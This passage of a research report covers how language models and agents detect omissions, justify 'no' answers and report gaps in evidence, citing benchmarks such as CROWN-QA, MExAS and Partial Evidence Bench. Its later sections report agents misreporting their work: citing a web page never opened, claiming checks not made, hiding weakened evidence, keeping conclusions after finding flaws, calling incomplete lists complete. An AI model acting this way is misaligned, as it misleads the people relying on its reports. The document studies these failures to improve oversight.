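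All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off. The researchers reran two of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to reason at least a little. Its best score on omissions was 0.683, against 0.961 on added or altered content, so omissions were still harder to detect. That design flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones. When the researchers counted any score below 10 as a flag, it caught 44.9% of the omissions with 9.6% false alarms. A stronger model can therefore catch some omissions with an ordinary prompt, although nobody has shown that this cut-off works on other notes.

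### Rewording, voting and optimising the prompt

The prompt for Composo's own judge included a line saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered the share of omissions the judge caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%. All three versions had a false-alarm rate of 12.1%, above the 10% that the researchers considered usable. Asking for omissions explicitly is still worthwhile, because it caught more of them without raising the false-alarm rate.

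Asking eight times and combining the answers helped little, raising the omission scores by between 0.01 and 0.05.

The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the errors it produces. For the best of the eight judges, the prompt GEPA selected raised the omission score by 0.004 on new consultations, far less than the score varied between runs. For a checker that looks up one fact at a time, the score rose by 0.052 on the consultations used to choose the prompt but fell by 0.023 on new ones. An optimised prompt therefore needs testing on cases that weren't used to choose it.

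One of GEPA's earlier prompts contained a good idea, which was to have the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. With reasoning off, the judge had nowhere to do this, and the prompt seemed useless until the researchers turned reasoning on.

### Two methods that list the facts first

That prompt became one of the two methods that worked. The model lists and checks the facts in a single answer, then gives a score from 0 to 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. The researchers ran the prompt three times on each note and used the majority result.

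The other method is a pipeline much like the procedure at the start of this section. One model lists the facts from the transcript, another discards weak or duplicate items and grades the rest, and a third checks whether the note contains each remaining fact. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is missing.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
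| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The single prompt catches more of the notes with omissions and costs a tenth as much, but it only flags the note, so a clinician has to reread all of it. The pipeline can identify what to check, such as whether the note records an allergy to clindamycin. A gap list has to name the gaps, so the pipeline is the better method to follow. Both methods still miss most of the notes with omissions.

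On a set of notes kept aside for testing, the pipeline caught 20.6% of omissions, with 2.1% false alarms, when it flagged any absent critical fact. Averaging the same answers into a coverage score caught only 7.6% at that false-alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. When the pipeline also flagged absent facts of supporting importance, it caught 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of clean notes.

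The pipeline did badly at spotting added or altered content, scoring 0.661, because adding an invented fact does not remove a real one. Users need a second check for unsupported claims.

The test may favour the pipeline, because the researchers built both the pipeline and the answer key by listing facts from transcripts, partly with the same models. Against this, they report that the crude 62-fact version, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, ranked the notes about as well. A physician also reviewed ten of the 35 notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. The physician did not know which judgement came from the pipeline, but was one of the study's authors.

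Better evidence comes from 261 notes by commercial scribes, in which any omissions occurred naturally. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes in which a panel of models had confirmed an omission. In 34 of those 45, it named the same fact as the panel, according to a rough text match. False alarms were much more common than on the constructed notes, at 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt, though some of these were probably real omissions that the panel had missed. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with confirmed omissions, with 5.2% false alarms. Anyone adopting either method should set its threshold using their own documents.

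### The list and the closed questions

To find out why listing helps, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Its score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which used a similar list but answered yes or no for each fact, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement and the yes-or-no questions for the rest. This split is approximate because the judge with the list was run only once, and the ordinary judge's score varied from 0.508 to 0.603 between runs.

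Reasoning also helped the ordinary judge, raising it to 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it, still short of the pipeline. So a model given a checklist should answer each item, because asking for an overall verdict instead wastes much of the checklist's value.

### Facts stated twice

Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but fully restated elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four, which is about its false-alarm rate. In one example, a critical finding was missing from the examination section, but the doctor's overall impression still referred to it.

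A presence check covers the whole document, so "yes" is correct when it finds the restatement. The note may still be deficient, depending on how people read it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a clinician who read only the expected section would miss it. The ward's summary could have the same fault if its list of actions mentioned "the three patients who arrived with symptoms" while its section on case numbers gave only the total of eleven.

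Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, but nobody has tested this. Checking this way would mean naming the section in each question, as in "Does the section on case numbers mention the patients who arrived with symptoms?"

### Letting the reviewer see the original conversation

The procedure depends on having the source, and a November 2026 study of software design measured how much the source helps. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, took 47 public design documents and planted nine defects in each: three omitted decisions, three contradictions of something the developer had agreed in conversation, and three errors visible in the document itself. Another model wrote a conversation for each document in which the developer stated every removed decision once. Reviewers using the same Claude Opus model then received either the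 document alone or the document with the conversation.

| Type of defect | Found with the conversation | Found from the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Error visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The result in the middle row is partly intentional, because Farrag discarded conflicts that a reviewer could find without the conversation. In one remaining conflict, a developer asks for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design specifies five minutes, which looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't seen the conversation.

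Omitted decisions often leave clues. One design required event logging but omitted the decision to turn off disk writes during tests, and a careful reader might ask how the tests avoid writing to disk. The document-only reviewer found 79 of the 141 omitted decisions in all three runs and 43 in none. More runs would not have found many of those 43, but the reviewer with the conversation usually found them.

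These reviewers did not list the decisions first, yet they found far more than the judges in the clinical study. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Farrag's reviewers could report as many problems as they liked. The document-only reviewer reported an average of 23 per document, and about 18 of those matched no planted defect. Nobody checked how many of the 18 were real. The conversations were also explicit and short, at around 2,000 words, though recall of omitted decisions was still 92% on 15 documents with conversations of about 10,000 words. Real discussions contain reversals and half-decisions, which would make the task harder.

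Farrag also tested a five-stage review tool from Google whose reviewers don't see the conversation. It found 53.9% of the omitted decisions, fewer than a single reviewer given only the document, and took five times as long. Giving a reviewer the conversation helped much more than adding stages.

### Do people miss omissions too?

People miss many omissions, but it is unclear whether omissions are harder to spot than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested radiologists on reports with planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, individual radiologists caught between 42% and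 92% of the omissions, but these were missing words that a reader could notice from the report alone.

In some psychology experiments with pictures, adults comparing two versions of a scene noticed added objects more often and faster than deleted ones. But Mondy and Coltheart, in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes*, note that in line drawings, people identified additions of whole objects better than deletions, while the reverse was true for parts of objects. These results don't show that people reading text have the models' weakness.

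People benefit from a model's list. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that highlights sentences in a medical record that a summary seems to have left out. A model scores each sentence for importance and for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. The system highlights a sentence if its importance score is at least τ and its missing score is at least γ. The researchers choose the two thresholds together, using documents with known omissions, so that the system overlooks at most 15% of a document's omissions on average. When they set τ first and added the γ test afterwards, the system overlooked between 19% and 50%.

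To reach such high recall, the system highlighted 26–29% of the sentences in short records and 62–72% in long ones, where it would save a clinician little effort.

Three clinicians tried the system in 75 reviews, always with the source beside the summary. Without highlighting, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With it, 79.0% were either found by the clinician or highlighted by the system, even if the clinician ignored the highlight, and the reviews took no longer. The share the clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. Omissions that the clinicians found but the system had not highlighted made up 22.3% of the total, so a person should still read the source after a model has checked it.

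## Reporting missing sources and what a failed search shows

A presence check can show that the ward's complaints file contains nothing about cleaning. How strongly this counts against the theory that cleaning slipped depends on how likely the file would be to contain a complaint if the theory were true. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence.

### How much a missing complaint counts

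Suppose that if cleaning slipped in March, there is a 0.9 probability that someone complained and the ward logged it. If cleaning did not slip, the probability is 0.05, because people sometimes complain about clean wards too. A model reads the whole log and finds no such complaint. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding nothing if cleaning slipped, divided by the probability of finding nothing if it did not:

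(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.11

Multiplying the odds before the search by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the manager thought poor cleaning was 50% likely before the search, her odds were 1 to 1. After the search, they are 0.11 to 1, a probability of about 10%.

Now suppose the model read only 30% of the log, chosen at random. If there is a complaint, the model had a 0.3 chance of seeing it, so the ratio becomes

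(1 − 0.3 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.73 / 0.985 ≈ 0.74

and the manager's 50% falls only to 43%.

| Share of the log read | Likelihood ratio | Probability that cleaning slipped, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 17% |
| 60% | 0.47 | 32% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 43% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% |

The last tenth of the log matters a lot. If cleaning got worse and the model stopped reading after 90% of the log, the chance that the unread part contains a complaint (0.09) is almost as high as the chance that no complaint reached the log (0.10).

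A search can miss a complaint for reasons other than unread pages. A keyword search for "cleaning" would miss "the toilet was filthy". If the search finds 80% of the complaints about cleaning, 0.8 replaces 0.3 in the formula and the ratio is 0.29. If somebody compiled the file for another purpose, such as a review of the food, the chance of finding a cleaning complaint in it may be close to zero, which would put the ratio close to 1 however carefully the model reads.

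The 0.9 also needs checking. If nurses settle most complaints on the spot, so that slipped cleaning would lead to a logged complaint with probability only 0.3, even a full reading of the log gives a ratio of 0.74 again. But the formula also assumes at most one complaint. If slipped cleaning would have led to three, reading 30% of the log would catch at least one of them about two times in three, and the ratio would be about 0.42. The manager doesn't have exact figures for any of this, but she can see from the formula that she should ask whether the file is the full log, how much of it the model read, and whether staff write such complaints down.

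### When a model may answer "no"

CROWN-QA, a benchmark that Min and colleagues released in August 2026, tests whether models can tell when evidence justifies a "no". Each case asks whether something exists and provides evidence in which it does not appear. The model must answer "no" or "unknown". As explained at the start of this report, "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete and covers everything the question asks about.

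If the manager asks whether anyone complained about the ward's cleaning in March, a complete log of the whole hospital's complaints from January to June satisfies both conditions. A complete log of visitors' complaints does not, because patients and staff may have complained too.

The main test has 2,500 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how they describe the evidence. In one pair, the question is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, but one attributes them to the conference's master index and the other to its highlights digest. The correct answer is "no" for the index and "unknown" for the digest. A model that always answers "no", or always answers "unknown", therefore gets half the cases wrong. Half of the pairs contrast complete evidence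 with partial evidence, and the other half contrast it with evidence that is complete but covers too narrow a scope.

The table shows two error rates for three small models. The first is over-closure, the share of "unknown" cases in which the model answered "no". The second is the share of justified "no" cases in which it answered "unknown".

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 12B |
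|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| States the rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, reason step by step | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, "unknown" if in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, then review the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Write out both scopes | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |

Stating the rule in the prompt reduced over-closure in all three models. Among the prompts that stated the rule, the one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning gave the best balance. Telling a model to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

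Most errors came from sources whose names only imply how much they cover. With the four main prompts, the models answered correctly for 82–100% of sources such as a "master index" but for at most 28% of sources such as a "highlights digest" or "activity feed". When the evidence stated its coverage outright, and the prompt gave the rule and asked for reasoning, the models got both members of a pair right 95–100% of the time. Labeling each document in the prompt therefore helps, for example "complaints file: a selection, not the full log". The label must describe the document the model actually has, because models did worse when the text mentioned a complete source that they had not been shown.

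### Writing down both scopes

The last prompt in the table asks for a short statement with three fields: the scope of the question, what the evidence covers and how completely, and whether the evidence covers the whole question. Among the statements that led to a wrong answer, the earliest error was most often in the description of the evidence (50% for Qwen, 45% for Haiku and 72% for Gemma). The statement is therefore useful even when the answer is wrong, because a person can compare the description with the document and see, for example, that the model mistook a digest for a full list.

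Min and colleagues tested the statement on real documents by asking models whether a phrase appeared in the titles of two collections of conference papers. Some prompts listed every title from only one collection, and others listed only some titles from both. When the scopes were written out, Haiku and Gemma recognised the one-collection lists as insufficient in 100% and 99% of cases, up from 63% and 1% with no rule. But they recognised the lists with missing titles in only 12% and 2% of cases, compared with 92% for Qwen. Writing out the scopes helped Haiku and Gemma recognise that a whole collection was missing, but they rarely recognised that individual titles were. Larger models may do better, but Min and colleagues did not test any.

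### What a search agent should report

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, so that it can open files, run code and search. When an agent reports that it found nothing, the reader needs to know how likely its search was to succeed. The agent's report should therefore separate

- documents it read, in full or in part
- documents it only searched, by keyword or with a program
- sources it tried and could not reach, with the methods it tried
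- sources it knew about and skipped.

The model should also state which of its conclusions depend on the material it hasn't read. For example, a missing laboratory report could overturn a conclusion about cleaning, while a missing staffing rota may not affect it.

### How much agents find and what they admit

Agents rarely volunteer such an account. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (November 2026) had three agents search ten large collections for every matching document. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent did each task ten times, each time on a random half of the collection. About 4–8% of the documents in a collection matched. The last three columns give recall.

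| What to find | Documents in the full collection | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that a passage contradicts | 290,956 | 20% | 26% | 75% |
| Court passages that cite a given case | 60,139 | 52% | 74% | 77% |
| Wrong summaries of a court's ruling | 50,579 | 24% | 34% | 34% |
| Claims that Wikipedia evidence refutes | 50,505 | 55% | 60% | 86% |
| Contract clauses of a given type | 8,306 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
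| Trial results in which an outcome decreased | 8,162 | 78% | 86% | 97% |
| Claims that several articles fail to support | 7,248 | 73% | 75% | 88% |
| Papers that report a given drug reaction | 7,108 | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Programs that failed a contest's tests | 6,109 | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| Clinical notes that contain an error | 4,676 | 96% | 96% | 97% |

The agents could recognise matching documents when given them. With only 100 documents per task, half of them matches, all three found about 93% of the matches and scored 93–94% on F1. In the full search, F1 fell to between 56% and 64%. Some of that fall comes from lower precision, which is harder to maintain when only one document in twenty is a match. The answer keys are also imperfect. A GPT-6.2 Sol judge attributed 58.5% of the 1,000 apparent false alarms it reviewed to labelling errors. Recall is the cleaner comparison, and it fell from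 about 93% to 63% for Sol, 70% for Astra and 82% for Opus.

Sol and Astra missed documents mainly because they did not read them. To find contradicted statements in the full collection, Sol looked at a few hundred records, wrote rules that matched signs of contradiction such as negations and conflicting numbers, and ran the rules over everything. Almost 99% of the documents never appeared in the text it processed. Such rules find some matches with little effort but miss others. Astra, for example, filtered claims by whether their words appeared in the evidence. It missed a claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings because both ratings appeared in the evidence. The agents' average recall also fell from 80% and 84% on a tenth of each collection to 48% and 53% on the whole collection.

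Opus usually divided the documents among dozens of helpers running a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Its recall hardly changed with the size of the collection, but it was expensive. Zhang and colleagues compared all three agents with a simple program that passes every document to a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, in batches of up to 20:

| | Recall | Precision | Cost for all ten tasks | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Runs that admitted the results might be incomplete |
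|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63% | 65% | $36 | 0.06 | 6 of 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 65% | $173 | 0.08 | 10 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 61% | $317 | 2.56 | 72 of 100 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 81% | 44% | $29 | 1.61 | not applicable |

For a collection of this size, then, having a weak model read everything is cheaper than letting a strong one choose what to read. A stronger model can then check the documents the weak one flagged. Reading everything still does not guarantee success. Opus's helpers saw most of the text of 81% of the court rulings, yet Opus found only 34% of the wrong summaries.

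The last column of the table comes from the agents' final messages. Fourteen of the 16 admissions by Sol and Astra concerned the largest collection. One of them stated that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed", which is what a reader needs to know. Opus mentioned a limitation of its method, such as keyword filtering, in another 27 runs. The prompts asked only for a file of answers, so these figures show what agents volunteer, not what they would report if asked. Leaving out such admissions also does less harm on the contract clauses and clinical notes, where recall was above 90%.

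Suppose someone asks whether a collection contains any report of a certain side effect, and isn't told that the search would find such a report 63% of the time. If the search never returns a false match, finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of 0.37 for the collection containing a report. At the 20% recall Sol had on contradicted statements, the ratio is 0.80, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that there is no such report.

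Because models sometimes claim to have made checks they didn't make, the counts in a search report should come from the agent's log. Zhang and colleagues used a method that anyone with the log can copy. For each document, a program collects the five-word sequences that occur in no other document and looks for them in the output of the agent's tools. If none appears, the agent never saw the document, and if at least half appear, it saw most of it. The method can overstate how much an agent read, since text can appear in the output without affecting the answer. It also doesn't measure how many matches the search missed, though the overlap between repeated searches allows a statistical estimate.

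### Tying a gap to the conclusions it affects

An AI assistant used inside a company often lacks permission to open some of the files relevant to a question. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether models notice that files are missing and report how this affects their answer. Tallam works for Kamiwaza, an enterprise AI company, and so has a commercial interest in the problem. The May 2026 benchmark has 72 tasks in three areas: checking a company before a deal, auditing compliance and responding to security incidents. Each task has six short invented documents. In 58 of the tasks, the model cannot see a document that matters to the answer.

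In one task, the model must review the liabilities around a firm called Westbridge MedTech and recommend whether a deal should proceed. It can see

- an adviser's memo that supports the deal, subject to some contractual complexity
- an update describing the position as stable
- a note that public disclosures reveal no material problem
- a progress tracker, which records the visible work as complete but notes that it excludes restricted internal files.

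A hidden internal memo reveals an uninsured liability that makes blocking the deal the correct recommendation, while the evidence without the memo points to proceeding with caution. The expected gap report includes the missing item (the liability annex), its location (the target's internal files), the conclusions it affects (the recommendation, the summary of risks and the list of serious problems) and the consequence (a recommendation isn't allowed without it under this task's rules).

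Tallam scores four things separately:

- **Answer correctness.** If the visible documents are enough, the model should give the full answer. If they are not, it should give the best partial answer or none, depending on the task's rules.
- **Completeness awareness.** The model should judge correctly whether the visible evidence is enough.
- **Gap-report quality.** This measures how far the model's report matches the expected one on the missing items, their location and the affected conclusions.
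- **Unsafe completeness.** This is the share of tasks with insufficient evidence in which the answer looks complete and has no correct gap report.

A single score would not be enough. A simple script that always returns the right answer for the visible documents, and never mentions a gap, scored 0.67 for answer correctness on the audit tasks. That was higher than any of the five models Tallam tried, but the script was unsafe on every task with insufficient evidence.

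| Model | Deals: unsafe | Deals: answer | Deals: gap report | Audits: unsafe | Audits: answer | Audits: gap report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

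Claude Haiku's 0.29 corresponds to six of the 21 deals with insufficient evidence, and GPT-4o's 0.05 to one. Llama never gave an unsafe answer, but its gap reports were poor. Noticing that something was missing was evidently easier than saying what it was and which conclusions it affected. Tallam tested only the Claude models on the security incidents. None gave an unsafe answer, but Haiku refused to answer 21% of the time when a partial answer would have been acceptable.

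These results are preliminary, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old. Tallam ran the models through different interfaces, so their order in the table could change. The tasks are also easier than they look, because the tracker mentions the restricted files and the head nurse's email mentions the laboratory report. A good score therefore shows that a model pays attention to such mentions, but it is little evidence that the model would notice a gap that no document mentions.

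### Replacing a source the agent could not get

Some agents lower their standard of evidence without saying so when they can't find a source. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 attempts by eight combinations of model and agent software to carry out research projects from idea to written report. In one project, an agent running GLM-5.2 had to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions from producing argan oil. It searched once for the energy used in pressing the oil and found nothing. The study on which the task was based was behind a paywall. The agent then used energy figures for rapeseed and coconut oil and chose its own values for transport and roasting. It never tried ecoinvent or Agribalyse, two standard databases for this kind of estimate.

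The agent disclosed the substitution among its limitations. But a reader would learn only that argan data was missing, not that the agent had given up after one search without trying the obvious databases. A search report with a "skipped" entry would have made that clear.

In a worse case, MiniMax M3 was comparing companies' ratings for environmental and social performance and cited a page on Volkswagen's website as a primary source. It had never opened that page, and its 25 attempts to open similar addresses had failed.

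Fei and colleagues used another AI agent to label the failures, and it found thin search coverage in 54.9% of the 800 attempts. Its labels generally agreed well with human experts' labels, but the researchers are less confident in this group of labels than in the others. The agents also had fixed limits on time and tokens, which may have led some to stop early.

In 82.5% of attempts, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged, which was the most common failure. One agent found that a simple model predicted a building's heating and cooling load 22.4% better than a neural network. In its own review, the agent noted that the network had barely trained and called the finding "uninterpretable", yet it still opened the abstract with the 22.4%. A language model can likewise list gaps at the end of a report without changing its conclusion, so it should rewrite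 the conclusion to fit the list.

### Files that a colleague already has

An agent may report that a source was "not provided" when it never asked for it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files had to work together. Each lead agent could look up the other agents in a directory and message them. In an antitrust case, the lead's memo listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet of sales data as "not reviewed because not provided". Two of the other agents had them, but the lead had contacted no one. In a zoning case, the lead reported that the text of the local ordinance was missing, although the only other agent had it.

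The graders gave the antitrust memo 0.75 and the zoning report 0.91, so their scores showed little sign of the problem. A long, competent document can earn most of the marks without the missing files.

Whether a lead asked for a file depended mostly on the wording of its task. Leads tended to contact colleagues when the task named the documents those colleagues held, and often ignored the directory otherwise. In one exception, a lead noticed that it had only four of the eight documents its task mentioned and asked a colleague for the other four. Shekkizhar and colleagues set out to catalogue failures and do not estimate how common each one is, but the remedy is easy to apply. The prompt can tell the agent who else may hold relevant files and require it to ask them before reporting a file as unavailable.

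Agents should also be careful about calling a source unreachable. One agent told its team that it could not look up the winner of the 2026 World Cup because its web tool had refused two requests. It could have reached the web from the command line, as an agent in another run did, but it never tried. If an agent lists the methods it tried, someone else can see what is left to try.

Some agents described their limits well without being told to. Before answering a lead's questions, one analyst said that it had only one document, an email, and listed five other items in the case that it did not have. The lead could then look for those items elsewhere instead of treating the analyst's silence about them as a finding.

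### A gap report for the ward

A gap report is a structured statement of what evidence is missing, why it is missing, and which conclusions depend on it. The following prompt for a gap report combines the two scopes from CROWN-QA, the fields of Tallam's reports, and new entries for the failures above, but this combination is untested.

> List every source you used, and every source you have not read that the documents mention or the question requires. For each one, state what it covers and whether that coverage is complete, partial or unknown. Then give its status: read in full, read in part, searched only, unreachable (list the methods you tried) or not tried. For each gap, state how you know about it, which conclusion it could change, who is likely to have the missing evidence and whether anyone has asked them. Conclude that something did not happen only if a source with complete coverage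 supports this. Finally, rewrite your conclusion to claim only what the sources you have read can support.

For the question "Why did recorded infections on the ward rise from five in February to eleven in March?", a good response would begin with the sources:

| Source | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly infection counts | Complete for January to March | Read in full |
| Summary of the April meeting | Partial: the numbering skips item 4 | Read in full |
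| Staffing rota | Complete for March | Read in full |
| Cleaning schedule | Planned cleaning only | Read in full |
| Complaints file | Unknown: may be a selection | Read in full |
| Head nurse's email | One message | Read in full |
| Laboratory report on the March samples | Unknown | Not tried |
| Full minutes of the April meeting | Unknown | Not tried |
| Records of completed cleaning | Unknown: may not exist | Not tried |
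| Testing policy for February and March | Unknown | Not tried |

It would then explain the gaps:

| Gap | How the model knows | Conclusion it could change | Who to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patients carried the same strain | The email mentions a laboratory report | Whether the infection spread on the ward | Laboratory (not yet asked) |
| Item 4 of the meeting | The summary jumps from item 3 to item 5 | Unknown until someone reads it | Whoever wrote the summary (not yet asked) |
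| Whether testing changed in March | No document mentions it, but testing changes often raise counts | Whether infections rose at all | Laboratory (not yet asked) |
| Whether the complaints file is the full March log | The file does not state how anyone compiled it | Whether the lack of cleaning complaints counts against poor cleaning | Complaints office (not yet asked) |
| Whether the planned cleaning took place | The schedule lists plans, not completed work | Whether cleaning slipped | Cleaning supervisor (not yet asked) |

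The rewritten conclusion might be: "Recorded infections rose from five to eleven. The documents do not show whether the rise came from more infections or more testing, or whether the infection spread on the ward. The complaints file contains nothing about cleaning, but this is evidence against poor cleaning only if the file is the full log."

The manager can fill two of the gaps with one call to the laboratory. If the complaints office confirms that the file is the full March log, the likelihood ratio for the missing complaint falls from near 1 to about 0.11, and she can put poor cleaning lower on her list.

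## Producing hypotheses that were not considered

One possible explanation in the ward's gap report is that testing changed in March. None of the six documents mentions testing, so the model had to supply that explanation itself. When asked for explanations, models tend to give a few familiar ones, and asking again often produces the same ones in different words.

### Why the same explanations keep coming back

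A model draws each token from the possible next tokens, weighted by probability. If articles about hospital infections discuss cleaning and hand-washing far more often than testing schedules, most answers will be about cleaning and hand-washing. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the repetition to training, which favours likely text and answers that people prefer, and to the usual ways of generating text, which favour probable continuations. Switching to another model may not help much, because different models also give similar answers to open-ended questions (*Forty Shades of Blue*, 2026). That paper trains a model to vary its answers, but most users can only change how they ask.

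*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for puzzles from recent scientific papers and compared them with the papers' own. Models that answered without reasoning gave hypotheses that resembled one another, while those from reasoning models were about as varied as the papers'. But all the models rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent. Only 0.8% of the papers proposed this, and for 90.6% of those papers, no model did. The ward needs such a hypothesis, that infections did not really rise, so it is safer to ask for it explicitly.

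### Puzzles with a complete answer key

To measure how many explanations a model misses, researchers need questions for which they know every valid answer. HypoSpace has three kinds of puzzle, all small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the evidence:

- **Causes:** The model learns which parts of a system respond when someone disturbs one of them, and proposes a diagram of what affects what. If disturbing C changes both A and B, C may affect each directly, or it may affect A, which then affects B.
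- **Blocks:** The model learns which squares of a grid hold blocks, as seen from above, and proposes how high each stack is. With stacks of one to three blocks, three occupied squares allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements.
- **Formulas:** The model learns whether offspring have a trait when the mother, the father, both or neither have it, for some of these combinations. It proposes a logical formula, such as "mother or father".

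The model makes N proposals, usually as many as there are valid hypotheses, and sees its earlier proposals each time. Chen, Lin and colleagues then calculate

- validity, the share of the N proposals that fit the evidence
- uniqueness, the share of the N proposals that do not repeat an earlier one
- recovery, which is recall over the full set of valid hypotheses.

Suppose 27 block arrangements fit the evidence and a model makes 27 proposals. If 24 of the proposals fit the evidence but include only nine different arrangements, validity is 24/27, or 89%, and recovery is 9/27, or 33%. If the three invalid proposals all differ, uniqueness is 12/27, or 44%.

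The table shows recovery at the easiest and hardest of three levels.

| Model | Causes, easy | Causes, hard | Blocks, easy | Blocks, hard | Formulas, easy | Formulas, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 80% | 96% | 85% | 83% | 36% |
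| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 51% | 100% | 49% | 70% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 7% | 59% | 14% | 38% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 2% | 19% | 6% | 29% | 11% |

Most of a model's proposals can be valid even when it misses nearly all of the hypotheses. On the hard causal puzzles, 73% of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, but only 23% were new, and it recovered 7% of the hypotheses.

The best three models had almost no trouble with the original cause and block puzzles, so the researchers gave them larger ones. The models recovered 58–72% of the 160 valid diagrams in the larger cause puzzle and 65–79% of the 125 valid arrangements in the larger block puzzle. Every proposal was valid, so they missed the rest only because they repeated earlier answers. All seven models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need even larger puzzles before they start repeating themselves.

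The formula results understate how well the models did, because HypoSpace can count two formulas as different even if they always agree, such as "mother" and "mother and (mother or father)". Two parents who each have or lack a trait make four combinations, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of inheritance. In one puzzle, 40 formulas fitted a single observation, but that observation leaves at most eight patterns. A list with one formula for each of eight patterns would cover every possible prediction but score only 20%.

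On that puzzle, GPT-4o found nine of the 40 formulas, and its output described the list as complete. Gemini stopped at 23 and Grok at 22, both on the grounds that their lists were sufficient. A model's statement that its list is complete is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also tested models on real data about six yeast genes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every valid hypothesis, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini recovered 86%. The other three models proposed no valid hypotheses. Repetition was not the main problem in this test.

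### How few new hypotheses repeated sampling finds

Suppose someone asks a model the same question N times, starting afresh each time, and the model gives explanation *h* with probability p(*h*). The chance that all N answers miss *h* is (1 − p(*h*))^N, so *h* appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p(*h*))^N. Adding this up over all the explanations gives the expected number of different ones:

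E = Σ [1 − (1 − p(*h*))^N]

Now suppose K favourite explanations share a total probability of α. Each favourite adds at most 1 to the sum. Each of the others adds at most N × p(*h*), because the chance of seeing something at least once can't exceed its chance on each draw added up over the draws. The others share a probability of 1 − α, so together they add at most N(1 − α). Therefore

E ≤ K + N(1 − α)

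If a model puts 98% of its probability on five explanations, 100 samples will contain at most 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 7 different explanations on average.

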